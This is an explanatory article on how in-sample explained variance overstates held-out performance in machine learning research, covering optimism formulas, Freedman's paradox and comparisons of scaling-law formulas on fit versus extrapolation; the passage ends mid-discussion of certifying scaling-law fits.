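# Variance decompositions in machine learning research that fit well in-sample and fail on held-out data

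## What explained variance measures, inside and outside the sample

A variance decomposition divides the variation in an outcome into shares credited to factors, components or terms. Machine learning researchers use decompositions to find out, for instance, which directions in a network's internal activity matter for its behavior, or which design choices separate strong models from weak ones. They usually judge a decomposition by its explained variance, written R², which they often compute in-sample, on the same data they used to fit or choose the decomposition. On held-out data, which played no part in fitting or choosing it, the same decomposition may do much worse, and sometimes worse than predicting the mean for every case.

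Suppose a team collects 40 language models and records ten facts about each, such as its size and the share of computer code in its training data. The team then fits a linear regression, which predicts a model's benchmark accuracy as a constant plus a weighted sum of the ten facts. It chooses the weights by least squares, the standard fitting method, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The team reports that "these factors explain 80% of the variance".

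The claim compares two sums. The first adds up the squared differences between each model's accuracy and the average accuracy. The second adds up the squared differences between each model's accuracy and the equation's prediction. The claim means only that the second sum is a fifth of the first. It does not mean that the equation gets 80% of the models right, or that its predictions are off by 20%. Because the errors are squared, a typical miss is √0.2, or about 45%, of the original spread. If accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the equation would typically miss by about 4.5 points.

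A factor can "explain" variance without causing it. Developers who train large models may also clean their data more carefully, and a regression without a variable for cleaning would then attribute some of its effect to size. The 80% total also doesn't determine each factor's share, because when factors are correlated, the split depends on the order in which the analyst enters them. The total measures fit only on these 40 models, so it doesn't show how well the regression would predict another model.

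### The held-out version and its benchmark

Written out, the measure is

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (mean squared deviation from the mean).

For least squares with a constant term, in-sample R² lies between 0 and 1. It cannot fall below 0 because setting every weight to zero and predicting the mean is always a possible fit.

On held-out data, R² can range from minus infinity to 1. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define it by comparing two predictors trained on the same n cases: the fitted account and a baseline that always predicts the training mean. A value of zero means the two predict equally well, and a negative value means the baseline predicts better. Because the training mean only estimates the true mean, the baseline's expected squared error is (n+1)/n times the variance of the outcome. Held-out R² also depends on the number of training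 cases, so the same ten factors could give a negative value when fitted to 40 models and a positive one when fitted to 400.

Large negative values should be interpreted carefully because many analysts use a different baseline. *Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) examines a published chart covering 15 psychology experiments, all but two of them small, each with a single yes-or-no predictor. The median in-sample R² was 0.051. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and predicts each part using an equation fitted to the other nine, the median was −0.128 and the lowest was −0.88. The chart's makers attributed this to overfitting, which is an odd explanation for an equation with one predictor.

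Simmons traced the lowest value, an R² of −8.077, to one test part of 11 people. The equation for that part was nearly identical to the equation for another part, which scored 0.019, but the people differed. On a nine-point scale, all 11 gave ratings of 7 or higher, and most gave a 9. Their mean was 8.73, against 6.91 in the training data. The software used the test part's mean as its baseline, which nobody could have known in advance. The 11 ratings hardly deviated from that mean, so the denominator of R² was tiny. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit this description, and with either one the training mean would have had a larger squared error than the equation did. With the training mean as the baseline, as in Hawinkel and colleagues, R² would therefore be a small positive number.

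The chart also averaged ten separate ratios. When Simmons pooled the errors from all ten parts before taking one ratio, the lowest value rose from −0.881 to −0.151 and the median to −0.031. The equations' errors on new people were almost the same size as their errors on the people used to fit them, so overfitting was not the problem. Software can also make predictions look better than they are. A popular R package squares the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each part, and the result cannot be negative however bad the predictions are. Anyone who reports a held-out R² should state which mean they used and how they combined the parts.

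### Why fitting flatters an account

Even with a sensible baseline, in-sample R² tends to be higher than R² on new data from the same source. Statisticians call the expected difference "optimism."

Shalizi (2019), in the textbook chapter *Evaluating Statistical Models*, derives the gap between in-sample and held-out error from one identity. For any particular setting of the weights, the average error in the sample equals the true expected error plus a term for sampling luck. If the analyst fixed the weights beforehand, the luck would average out to zero. But the analyst picks the weights with the lowest in-sample error, and that error can be low because the weights are good or because of luck in this sample. Almost always both contribute, and the part due to luck does not carry over to new data.

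The chapter's illustration uses 20 points scattered around a parabola. Shalizi fits ten polynomials to them, from a flat line up to degree nine. In-sample error never rises with the degree, since every polynomial is also a polynomial of the next degree with one coefficient at zero. The fitted parabola has the lowest error on 20,000 fresh points, and the curves that fit better in-sample do much worse. The flat line and the straight line also do worse than the parabola, but because they are too simple to match its shape with any parameter values. This second kind of failure is called misspecification, and it can occur in a model with very few parameters.

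For least squares, the optimism has an exact formula. Suppose there are n cases and p free parameters (the weights and the constant, which are fitted to the data), and each outcome contains random noise with variance σ². Suppose also that the inputs are fixed, so new outcomes are observed at the same input values as the old ones.

The noise in n outcomes can point in n independent directions, and an equation with p adjustable weights can match any noise exactly in p of them. The expected noise left over in-sample is therefore σ²(1 − p/n), where σ² is the noise variance. New outcomes have different noise, so the old noise that the equation matched becomes an error in its predictions. This error adds σ²p/n to the unavoidable σ², for a total of σ²(1 + p/n). The two figures differ by 2pσ²/n because each weight lowers the expected in-sample error by σ²/n and raises the expected error on new data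 by the same amount.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the same result and a more general expression for other fitting methods, in which optimism is 2/n times the sum, over all cases, of the covariance between a case's outcome and its fitted value. The more each fitted value depends on its own case's outcome, the more in-sample error understates the error on new outcomes. With fixed inputs, a wrong functional form does not change the optimism of least squares, because the misfit adds equally to both errors.

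New cases, however, seldom repeat the old input values. A 41st language model will have its own size and training data. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, new input values can only raise the expected error or leave it unchanged. The error can rise because the sample estimates the weights poorly in directions where its inputs barely vary, and a new case may lie far out in one of those directions. When the inputs are Gaussian and the linear form is correct, the increase is exactly (σ²p/n) × (p+1)/(n−p−1). This is negligible when the number of parameters p is much smaller than the number of cases n, but it grows very quickly as p approaches n.

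### Forty models and ten columns of noise

If we replaced the ten facts about each of the 40 models with random numbers, these factors would have no connection with accuracy. A perfect method would therefore attribute none of the variance to them.

JoramSoch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves that when least squares is fitted to pure noise, the expected in-sample R² is (p−1)/(n−1), where p is the number of predictors including the constant and n is the number of observations. With 40 observations, ten predictors and a constant, that is 10/39, or about 0.26. The formula in JoramSoch (2025), *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*, gives a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a team with ten meaningless factors could easily find an R² of 0.35.

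If the random predictors are Gaussian, the held-out figure follows from a formula that Richard Darlington published in 1968 and Herzberg (1969) records in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*. The expected squared error on new cases is the noise variance times (N−2)/(N−n−2) times (N+1)/N, where N is the number of cases and n the number of predictors. With N = 40 and n = 10, this is 38/28 times 41/40 times the noise variance. The baseline of predicting the training mean has an expected error of 41/40 times the noise variance. The regression's expected error is therefore 38/28 times the baseline's, and the held-out R² is 1 − 38/28, or about −0.36.

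As a second check, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula for a regression without a constant gives a ratio of 39/29, or 1.34, for 40 cases and ten predictors. The version with a constant gives 1.36.

The table sets the noise variance to 1 and follows the same fitted equation from the data it was built on to new models.

| Where the equation is scored | Expected squared error of the equation | Expected squared error of the mean | R² |
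|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 models used for fitting | 0.725 | 0.975 | 0.26 |
| The same predictor values, new outcomes | 1.275 | 1.025 | −0.24 |
| New models with new predictor values | 1.391 | 1.025 | −0.36 |

The equation's error rises by 0.55 between the first two rows, which is 2pσ²/n with p = 11 and n = 40. The last row includes the additional error from new inputs. Most of the problem comes from the small number of models. With 400 models instead of 40 and the same ten columns of noise, the expected in-sample R² would be 0.025 and the held-out value about −0.026.

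### Adjusted R² and the predictors that an analyst throws away

Adjusted R² is a long-standing correction for this. It replaces 1 − R² with (1 − R²)(N−1)/(N−n−1), again with n predictors and a constant. In the noise example, it reduces the in-sample value of 10/39 to exactly zero, which is correct because the ten columns are unrelated to accuracy.

That figure differs from the held-out R², which was −0.36. Herzberg separates two quantities that researchers often confuse. The first, which adjusted R² estimates, is the fit that the best possible equation would achieve in the whole population. The second is the fit that the equation estimated from this sample would achieve on new cases, which is lower because its weights contain errors. For the team that reported 80%, adjusted R² would be about 0.73, while Darlington's formula gives an expected held-out value near 0.63. This estimate of a 17-point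 drop from the reported 80% assumes that the linear form is correct, that the new models come from the same source as the old, and that the team chose its ten factors before looking at the data.

The last assumption often fails, and adjusted R² does not correct for this. The statistician David Freedman showed this in a 1983 simulation. He generated 100 cases with 50 predictors of pure noise and ran a regression on all 50. He then kept only the predictors with a p-value below 0.25, a loose threshold, and ran a second regression on them using the same 100 cases. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the predictor had no effect, so about a quarter of useless predictors will pass this test by chance.

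Freedman repeated the exercise ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times. The mean R² fell from 0.50 in the first regression to 0.31 in the second, but the mean p-value for the regression as a whole also fell, from a nonsignificant 0.50 to 0.011, which many journals would accept as a finding.

Adjusted R² is also misleading after screening. Before screening, it is zero on average, because fitting 50 parameters to 100 cases accounts for the entire R² of 0.50. After screening, about 12 or 13 predictors remain, and their R² of 0.31 gives an adjusted value of about 0.21. The formula counts only the predictors in the final equation, not the 37 or so that the analyst tried and discarded, even though choices made after seeing the data act like additional free parameters. Darlington's stricter formula would still give roughly 0.10. The true held-out value is negative,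 since the remaining predictors contain no information about the outcome and every nonzero weight adds error.

*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) quotes Freedman's conclusion that researchers who start with many unrelated variables and no clear specification, and apply the usual techniques without caution, will end up with equations that only seem to explain a great deal. The paper's simulations used 40 cases and 20 noise predictors, with stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. When a predictor was selected for the final equation, its 95% confidence interval contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time.

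Stepwise selection also distorts estimates of real effects. In a second simulation, Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a weak true weight of 0.05. Its average estimate in the equations that stepwise selection produced was 0.168, more than three times the true value, because a weak predictor tends to pass the test only in samples that exaggerate it. They attribute the problem to picking a single best equation out of many on a small sample and then reasoning as if it had been the only candidate, and they think most other ways of picking would give similar results.

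Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, studied a more realistic case than 50 columns of pure noise by mixing real predictors with useless ones. In most samples, a large percentage of the selected variables were still noise, and the adjusted R² of the selected set was still highly inflated.

Selection does less harm when it discards only a few candidates. Kennedy, in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, simulated students' career expectations from survey data and kept the best five, six or seven of nine predictors. Adjusted R² was the most biased estimate of performance on new cases in almost all 18 experiments. A formula by Charles Stein, of which Darlington's is an algebraic rearrangement, did best in 12 of them. This is somewhat reassuring for selection that discards two candidates out of nine, but it does not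 carry over to a search through dozens.

Held-out data can expose the problem if the analyst keeps it out of both the screening and the fitting. If Freedman had screened his 50 predictors on all 100 cases and then set 20 aside for testing, those 20 cases would already have influenced which predictors he kept, and the test result would have been too favorable.

### A share of variance belongs to a population

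Even if a team studies thousands of models, chooses its factors in advance and measures every effect precisely, an explained variance of 80% applies only to that collection of models, because the figure depends on how much the factors vary within it.

In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) raises a model's score by 10 points. Across a broad collection of models, compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten, so it contributes 10², or 100, to the variance in scores. Differences in training data, unrelated to compute, contribute 15, and unpredictable noise contributes 10, for a total of 125. Compute therefore explains 80% of the variance and training data explains 12%.

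If we restrict the collection to models that use similar amounts of compute, the standard deviation of compute is smaller, say a quarter of an order of magnitude. Compute's contribution to the variance then falls to 2.5², or 6.25, and the total variance falls to 31.25.

| Source of variation | Share among all models | Share among models of similar cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 80% | 20% |
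| Training data | 12% | 48% |
| Noise | 8% | 32% |

In both collections, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and a prediction from compute alone misses by about 5 points. But the order of the two factors' shares is reversed, so a reader who took the shares as a ranking of importance would draw opposite conclusions from the two columns. A factor that never varies has a share of zero. If all the models share one architecture, for example, architecture explains none of the variance, even if replacing it would ruin every model.

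R² can therefore differ between two data sets because the cases are spread differently, even if the predictions are equally accurate. A held-out set that covers a wider range than the fitted data can produce a higher R² than the in-sample one. A narrow set can produce a low or negative R² from an equation that predicts as accurately as before, much as happened with the 11 people in the psychology experiment. The error in its original units, in this case points of accuracy, is worth reporting with any R² because it helps distinguish a change in spread from a change in prediction quality.

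Which cases to hold out depends on the population a claim is about. A random split holds out cases that resemble the fitted ones, so it measures how much the in-sample fit overstates the fit on new cases from the same population. A grouped split holds out whole groups, such as all the models from one developer, and tests whether the fit carries over to new groups. An extrapolation test uses cases beyond the range of the fitted data, such as training runs larger than any in the sample, where an equation with the wrong shape may fail badly even if it passed a random split.

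## Scaling-law formulas compared on fit and on extrapolation

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from the resources used to train it. Performance is usually measured by the loss, an error score that falls as predictions improve. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Developers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to predict runs that are too expensive to try first. A scaling law is therefore not much use unless it extrapolates accurately beyond the runs it was fitted to.

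The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are the formula's free parameters. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and the other two terms are the extra loss from a limited network and from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so doubling N cuts the network term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by about 18%. Because the terms add, enlarging the network lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is.

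For years, researchers judged scaling-law formulas mostly by how well they fit the data. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai complained in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) that researchers often didn't test extrapolation, and showed that the exponent that fits a curve best can be quite different from the one that extrapolates best. Extrapolation tests are now easier to find. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero and colleagues, 2026) includes held-out points in every plot of fitted curves. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will observe, fits several formulas to 47 checkpoints of networks with up to 2 billion parameters and scores them on 33 checkpoints of networks with 4 or 8 billion.

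### A formula with three sources of excess loss

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) starts from situations that the Chinchilla formula cannot describe. The formula has one variable for data, so it cannot distinguish a million examples used once from a thousand examples used a thousand times. It cannot represent overfitting, in which a larger network does worse on new data because it has memorized a small training set. Its predicted loss also goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, although a network that guesses uniformly has a finite loss.

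Their replacement is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

D now counts only unique examples, while T counts all examples processed in training, including repeats. The three terms of h represent undercapacity (the network is too small), undertraining (it has processed too few examples) and overfitting (it is large relative to its unique data). L₀ is the loss of uniform guessing, which is determined by the task and not fitted, leaving eight free parameters. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀. The formula reduces to Chinchilla's when every example appears once, h is small, and overfitting is negligible.

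In Bryant and Liu's fit to TinyStories, a corpus of simple short stories, the vocabulary has 2,000 tokens, so L₀ is ln 2,000, or 7.60, and the fitted E is 0.873. At the center of the data, a network with 3.2 million parameters makes 25 passes over 2.2 million unique tokens. The undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting terms are 0.094, 0.100 and 0.112, which add up to an h of 0.306, so h/(1 + h) is 0.234. The predicted loss is 0.873 + 6.73 × 0.234, or about 2.45. Doubling the unique data would shrink the overfitting term to 0.080 and lower the loss to about 2.32.

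### Nine grids and four measurements

Bryant and Liu compared formulas on nine grids, each a collection of training runs at many combinations of network size, data and duration. They ran the training for four of the grids themselves: classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-100), networks that predict the pressure of a fluid in a porous material (Darcy), and small language models on TinyStories. The other five grids come from published language-model studies and are called Chinchilla, Muennighoff, Gadre, Porian and Farseer.

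The new formula was compared mainly with five others. Chinchilla's has five parameters. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues' formula has seven and replaces the data count with an "effective" amount that levels off as examples repeat. The Farseer formula, by Houyi Li and colleagues, has nine and lets the floor and the data term's size and exponent vary with network size. The broken power law of Ethan Caballero and colleagues changes slope at fitted breakpoints and has nine parameters when there are two breakpoints. M4, from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, has three parameters and a single input.

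Bryant and Liu measured each formula's error in four ways:

- in-sample, on all the runs used for fitting
- under a random split into five parts, predicting each part from the other four
- on roughly the most expensive tenth of the runs, after fitting to the cheaper ones
- on the runs with the most unique data, after fitting to those with less

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, so an error of 0.10 means predictions are typically off by about 10% of the loss. Each figure is the median over 200 refits to resampled data, except those for the random split.

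Two extrapolation tests on each of nine grids give 18 comparisons. The new formula had the lowest median error in 16 of them, typically by a factor of 1.5 over the next-best formula. It lost on the TinyStories runs that used the most compute and on the largest MNIST data set.

A few of the new formula's 16 wins are weaker than the total suggests. The Gadre grid has only 35 runs, and each of its two tests holds out four. Every formula has the same errors on both tests, so they evidently held out the same four runs, and the two wins should count as one. On the largest-data test of the Farseer grid, the errors of the new formula and Farseer's both round to 0.007. On the Porian runs that used the most compute, the new formula beat Muennighoff's in 62% of the refits. Bryant and Liu report p-values below 0.001 for all 16 wins, but they treat 200 refits to resampled versions of one data set as independent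 trials. The p-values therefore support only the claim that the new formula wins more than half of the refits, which is weaker than a claim about new training runs.

The people who proposed the winning formula also ran the comparison. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained their own language models on repeated data and generally found that a different formula fitted better. That formula, from Justin Lovelace and colleagues, adds an overfitting penalty to Chinchilla's terms. The penalty is zero for a single pass over the data and grows with further passes and larger networks.

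### The TinyStories runs

The TinyStories results show most clearly how a good fit can mislead.

| Formula | Free parameters | In-sample | Random split | Most expensive runs | Largest data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.056 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 9 | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.336 | 0.221 |
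| M4 (unique data as input) | 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.222 |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.127 | 0.062 |

Of the six formulas, the new one fits best in-sample, with Muennighoff's close behind and Chinchilla's well back. On the runs that used the most compute, the new formula's typical error grows from about 8% of the loss to about 20%, and it does worse than both Muennighoff's and Chinchilla's. Farseer's formula, which fits worst in-sample, ranks second on those runs.

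The random split did not reveal a problem, as its errors were within 0.003 of the in-sample errors for every formula. The theory of optimism would lead us to expect this, because the grid has 300 measurements and the new formula has only eight free parameters. For least squares with those numbers, the error on new cases from the same source should be only about 3% higher than in-sample, or 0.078 instead of 0.076. A random split is good at detecting when a formula has too many free parameters, which was not the case here.

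The random split was also an easy test. Each of the 30 training runs on this grid branches into ten measurements at different durations, so a measurement held out at random nearly always has others from the same run among the fitted data. Bryant and Liu describe the random split as close to interpolation, since the fitted runs surround each held-out run on every axis. The runs that use the most compute are not surrounded in this way.

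The reversal is fairly clear against Muennighoff's formula but less so against Chinchilla's. In refits to the same resampled data, the new formula had a lower error than Muennighoff's only 6% of the time and a lower error than Chinchilla's 35% of the time. Muennighoff's error of 0.079 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.273, so a developer who relied on that formula could have seen a much larger error. Bryant and Liu respond to these two defeats by recommending a prediction interval around any extrapolated loss.

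They don't explain what went wrong, but some of the failure seems to come from the saturating shape of the fraction h/(1 + h). Replacing the fraction with plain h barely changes the in-sample error (0.077) or the random-split error (0.078), but it lowers the error on the runs that used the most compute from 0.183 to 0.123. The saturating shape isn't a mistake in general, because the formula does better with it on the MNIST and CIFAR-100 runs that used the most compute.

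The direction of extrapolation also matters. On the largest TinyStories data set, the new formula has the lowest error of the six, though four of the six are nearly tied. On the largest MNIST data set, Chinchilla's formula predicts the held-out runs slightly better than the new formula does, with an error of 0.124 against 0.137, even though its in-sample error is higher, at 0.230 against 0.130.

Baron and colleagues used the published parameter values of Lovelace and colleagues' formula to calculate the best achievable loss on 100 million unique tokens at increasing computing budgets. The predicted loss falls until about 10^18 operations and then rises, which is strange because a developer with more computing power can always leave some of it unused. Lovelace and colleagues had tested their recommendations only at budgets where the curve was still falling.

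When Baron and colleagues trained networks according to a refitted version, the loss did get worse beyond about 10^19 operations, partly because the training recipe used the same weight decay, a setting that restrains overfitting, for all runs. Adjusting weight decay for each run and averaging several networks brought the loss below 3.20, from a previous best of 3.35. The overfitting penalty therefore partly reflected the training recipe, and a scaling law fitted under one recipe may not hold under another.

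### Bad fits and easy tests

Farseer's formula fails on MNIST in a much simpler way. Its in-sample error is 0.778, so its predictions are typically off by a factor of 2.2, rising to 3.9 on the runs that used the most compute. Its inputs are network size and total examples processed, but not the number of unique examples. The MNIST grid includes networks of the same size that processed 100,000 images drawn from a set of either ten or 60,000. The formula has to predict the same loss for both, whatever values its nine parameters take.

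This is misspecification, and it is visible in the in-sample error. Bryant and Liu's own formula fails in much the same way without its overfitting term, the only term that contains the unique data. Removing that term raises the formula's in-sample error on MNIST from 0.130 to 0.750. On the Farseer grid, where no run repeats its data, the Farseer formula has an in-sample error of 0.004 and an extrapolation error of 0.007.

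Extrapolation looks easier than fitting on the Muennighoff grid, where all six formulas have lower error on the highest-compute runs than in-sample. The new formula's error falls from 0.128 to 0.060, Muennighoff's from 0.181 to 0.083, and Chinchilla's from 0.208 to 0.093. The formulas rank in the same order on both.

The held-out errors are probably lower than the in-sample errors because the expensive held-out runs are easier to predict than the runs used for fitting. This grid contains runs with up to 9,000 passes over the same data, which are probably the hardest to fit, and they raise the average in-sample error. The largest-data test excludes the smallest data sets by construction, and its errors are also well below the in-sample errors. The data are also noisy at three settings, where repeated runs of the same configuration differ in loss by 0.17 to 0.36. A held-out error below the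 in-sample error therefore doesn't prove that a formula extrapolates well, and it is safer to compare formulas on the same held-out runs.

A random split can also make a formula that extrapolates well look unreliable. On the Chinchilla grid, the new formula's error under the random split ranges from 0.005 to 0.090 across the five parts and averages 0.028, twice its in-sample error. But in both extrapolation tests on that grid, its error is 0.008, the lowest of the six formulas.

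### When another free parameter helps

Bryant and Liu also tested a version of their formula with one fewer parameter. It replaces N^γ/D^δ in the overfitting term with (N/D)^γ, so network size and unique data share an exponent.

| Grid | In-sample, two exponents | In-sample, one exponent | Most expensive runs, two exponents | Most expensive runs, one exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.130 | 0.481 | 0.127 | 1.136 |
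| CIFAR-100 | 0.062 | 0.278 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| Darcy | 0.117 | 0.280 | 0.169 | 0.308 |
| TinyStories | 0.076 | 0.123 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Muennighoff | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Porian | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Gadre | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Chinchilla | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Farseer | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The second exponent is worth including on the four grids that Bryant and Liu trained, because the fitted exponents for network size and unique data differ too much to merge. On MNIST, for instance, they are 0.11 and 0.58, so forcing them to be equal distorts both. On the Muennighoff grid they are 0.79 and 0.85, so merging them loses little.

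The other four published grids never repeat data, so total examples and unique examples are the same number. The overfitting and undertraining terms then account for the same variation, and the runs can hardly determine an extra exponent. Bryant and Liu report that the shared exponent improves extrapolation on the language-model grids, but in their tables the improvement exceeds 0.001 only on the Muennighoff grid.

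Parameter count is a poor guide to a formula's flexibility. Adding a second breakpoint to the broken power law adds three parameters but leaves its in-sample error unchanged to three decimals on all nine grids. The resulting nine-parameter formula fits almost exactly as well as M4, which has three parameters. Both formulas describe each run by a single number, so changing the shape of the curve cannot recover information that number leaves out.

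One well-placed parameter can do a lot more. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add a single exponent k to the Chinchilla formula:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k equals 1, this formula is the same as Chinchilla's. For any other value of k, the benefit of a larger network depends on how much data it is trained on.

On the Farseer grid, Chinchilla's formula had an R² of 0.995 for held-out runs inside the range of the fitted data. Its remaining errors were small in the middle of the grid and grew toward the corners, where a large network has little data or a small one has a lot. For networks larger than any in the fitted data, its average error was 1.48% of the loss, compared with 0.47% with the extra exponent. For longer training, the errors were 1.98% and 0.88%, respectively.

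On Videau and colleagues' own grid, the error for runs beyond both limits fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, although only three runs were that large. On seven such runs from the Farseer data, it fell only slightly, from 2.46% to 2.31%. On other data where the fitted k was close to 1, the two formulas did about equally well.

Videau and colleagues also found that the nine-parameter Farseer formula did worse than theirs in most tests, and they suggest that the shape of a formula matters more than its parameter count. That may be right, but their figures for the Farseer formula differ greatly from Bryant and Liu's. On held-out runs inside the range of the Farseer grid, Videau and colleagues report an average error of 1.73%, more than twice Chinchilla's. On a random split of nearly the same runs, Bryant and Liu report about 0.3%, a third of Chinchilla's. The formula is known to be hard to fit, and Bryant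 and Liu restarted the optimizer from up to 200 random points. Videau and colleagues tried several optimizers without much improvement and concede that difficulty in fitting may account for part of the gap.

### Separable and coupled formulas for vision-language models

In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice between two formulas for models that answer questions about images. They tested 26 models at several image sizes on four benchmarks, which gave 650 error rates. Their "separable" law has the Chinchilla form, with the number of visual tokens (the pieces a model divides an image into) in place of the number of training tokens. The "coupled" law adds a term that depends on the product of model size and the number of visual tokens. They fitted both laws to 20 groups of error rates, each from one model series on one benchmark.

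With exponents shared across all groups, the coupled law's in-sample sum of squared errors was 3.1% lower than the separable law's, but it used 21 more free parameters. The separable law scored 115 points better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each parameter. The coupled law's closer fit improved its score by 21 points, while its extra parameters worsened it by 136.

Zhao and colleagues then used grouped splits, holding out every model of one size, or every result at one image size, and predicting the omitted results. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, first for all held-out sizes and then excluding the smallest and largest, so that only interpolation remains.

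| Exponents | Omitted | Separable, all levels | Coupled, all levels | Separable, interior | Coupled, interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group | Model size | 5.77 | 7.81 | 4.47 | 4.46 |
| Separate for each group | Image size | 6.01 | 5.99 | 4.56 | 4.55 |
| Shared by all groups | Model size | 6.55 | 5.79 | 6.08 | 5.12 |
| Shared by all groups | Image size | 7.63 | 8.91 | 6.06 | 5.44 |

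Zhao and colleagues conclude that the simpler, separable law predicts omitted configurations at least as well as the coupled law. This holds when each group has its own exponents, as in their main analysis. With shared exponents, the coupled law had the lower error in three of four comparisons, even though the separable law had the better information-criterion score under those conditions. Only two of the eight differences are clearly distinguishable from zero. In one, the separable law did better across all omitted model sizes with group-specific exponents. In the other, the coupled law did better on interior model sizes with shared exponents.

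With separate exponents, the two laws perform practically the same when the omitted models are of interior sizes. The coupled law does two percentage points worse only when the omitted models are the smallest or largest in their series, so its additional term hurt only extrapolation.

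## Whether the separate terms of a scaling law can be trusted

The comparisons so far judged formulas by the total loss they predict. The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, also divides that loss into a floor (E), a part due to limited model size (A/N^α) and a part due to limited data (B/D^β). *Fast and Simplex* (2025) repeats the usual interpretation of E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face. A formula can predict the total well and still divide it wrongly, because an error in one term can cancel an error in another. Statisticians call it non-identifiability when several incompatible accounts fit the available data equally well.

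### Two floors for the same data

Suppose data is unlimited, so the formula reduces to L = E + A/n^α, where n is the network's size in hundreds of millions of parameters. A team trains networks with 100 to 800 million parameters. The table compares two hypothetical laws. The high-floor law has E = 1.80, A = 0.80 and α = 0.35, and the low-floor law has E = 1.60, A = 1.00 and α = 0.26.

| Parameters | High-floor law | Low-floor law |
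|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 200 million | 2.428 | 2.435 |
| 400 million | 2.292 | 2.297 |
| 800 million | 2.186 | 2.182 |
| 8 billion | 1.973 | 1.920 |
| 80 billion | 1.877 | 1.776 |
| Unlimited | 1.800 | 1.600 |

At the four sizes the team trained, the laws differ by at most 0.3% of the loss. But reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 276 billion parameters under the high-floor law and 21 billion under the low-floor law. Even in the team's existing runs at 800 million parameters, limited size accounts for 0.39 of the loss under one law and 0.58 under the other.

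A series expansion shows why the laws are so hard to tell apart. With u = ln n, the decaying term is A − Aαu + Aα²u²/2 − …, so at the small end of the range the curve has level E + A, slope −Aα and bend Aα². Both laws have a level of 2.60, and their slopes are close, at −0.28 and −0.26. Their bends differ more, at 0.098 and 0.068, but the bend is hard to measure over a short range of sizes. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a cancellation of this kind in fits of E, A and α, and finds the problem severe for sums of several power laws. Longer ranges help, but Bryant and Liu call E the hardest parameter to identify because it requires runs in which size, unique data and training duration are all large, which are the most expensive.

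The data can still rule out some floors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves to six language models from the Pythia series with and without the floor, E. Leaving E out nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times as large. A floor of zero therefore fit visibly badly, but choosing between the example's floors of 1.6 and 1.8 is much harder.

Different parameter settings can also fit real training runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published collections of runs, including Chinchilla's own, using the standard procedure of starting an optimizer from a grid of initial values and keeping the best result. They then looked for other parameter settings that fit at least as well, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute. Under the most pessimistic setting, reaching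 the same loss required 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic, depending on the collection.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, and the looser a fit is, the more parameter settings match or beat it. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore built an algorithm that can certify how good a fit is. It rewrites the formula so that raising any parameter raises every prediction for the fitted runs. If each parameter is limited to a range, forming a box of possible settings, the predictions at the box's lowest and highest corners then bound all the predictions inside it, and hence the fitting error. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the others.

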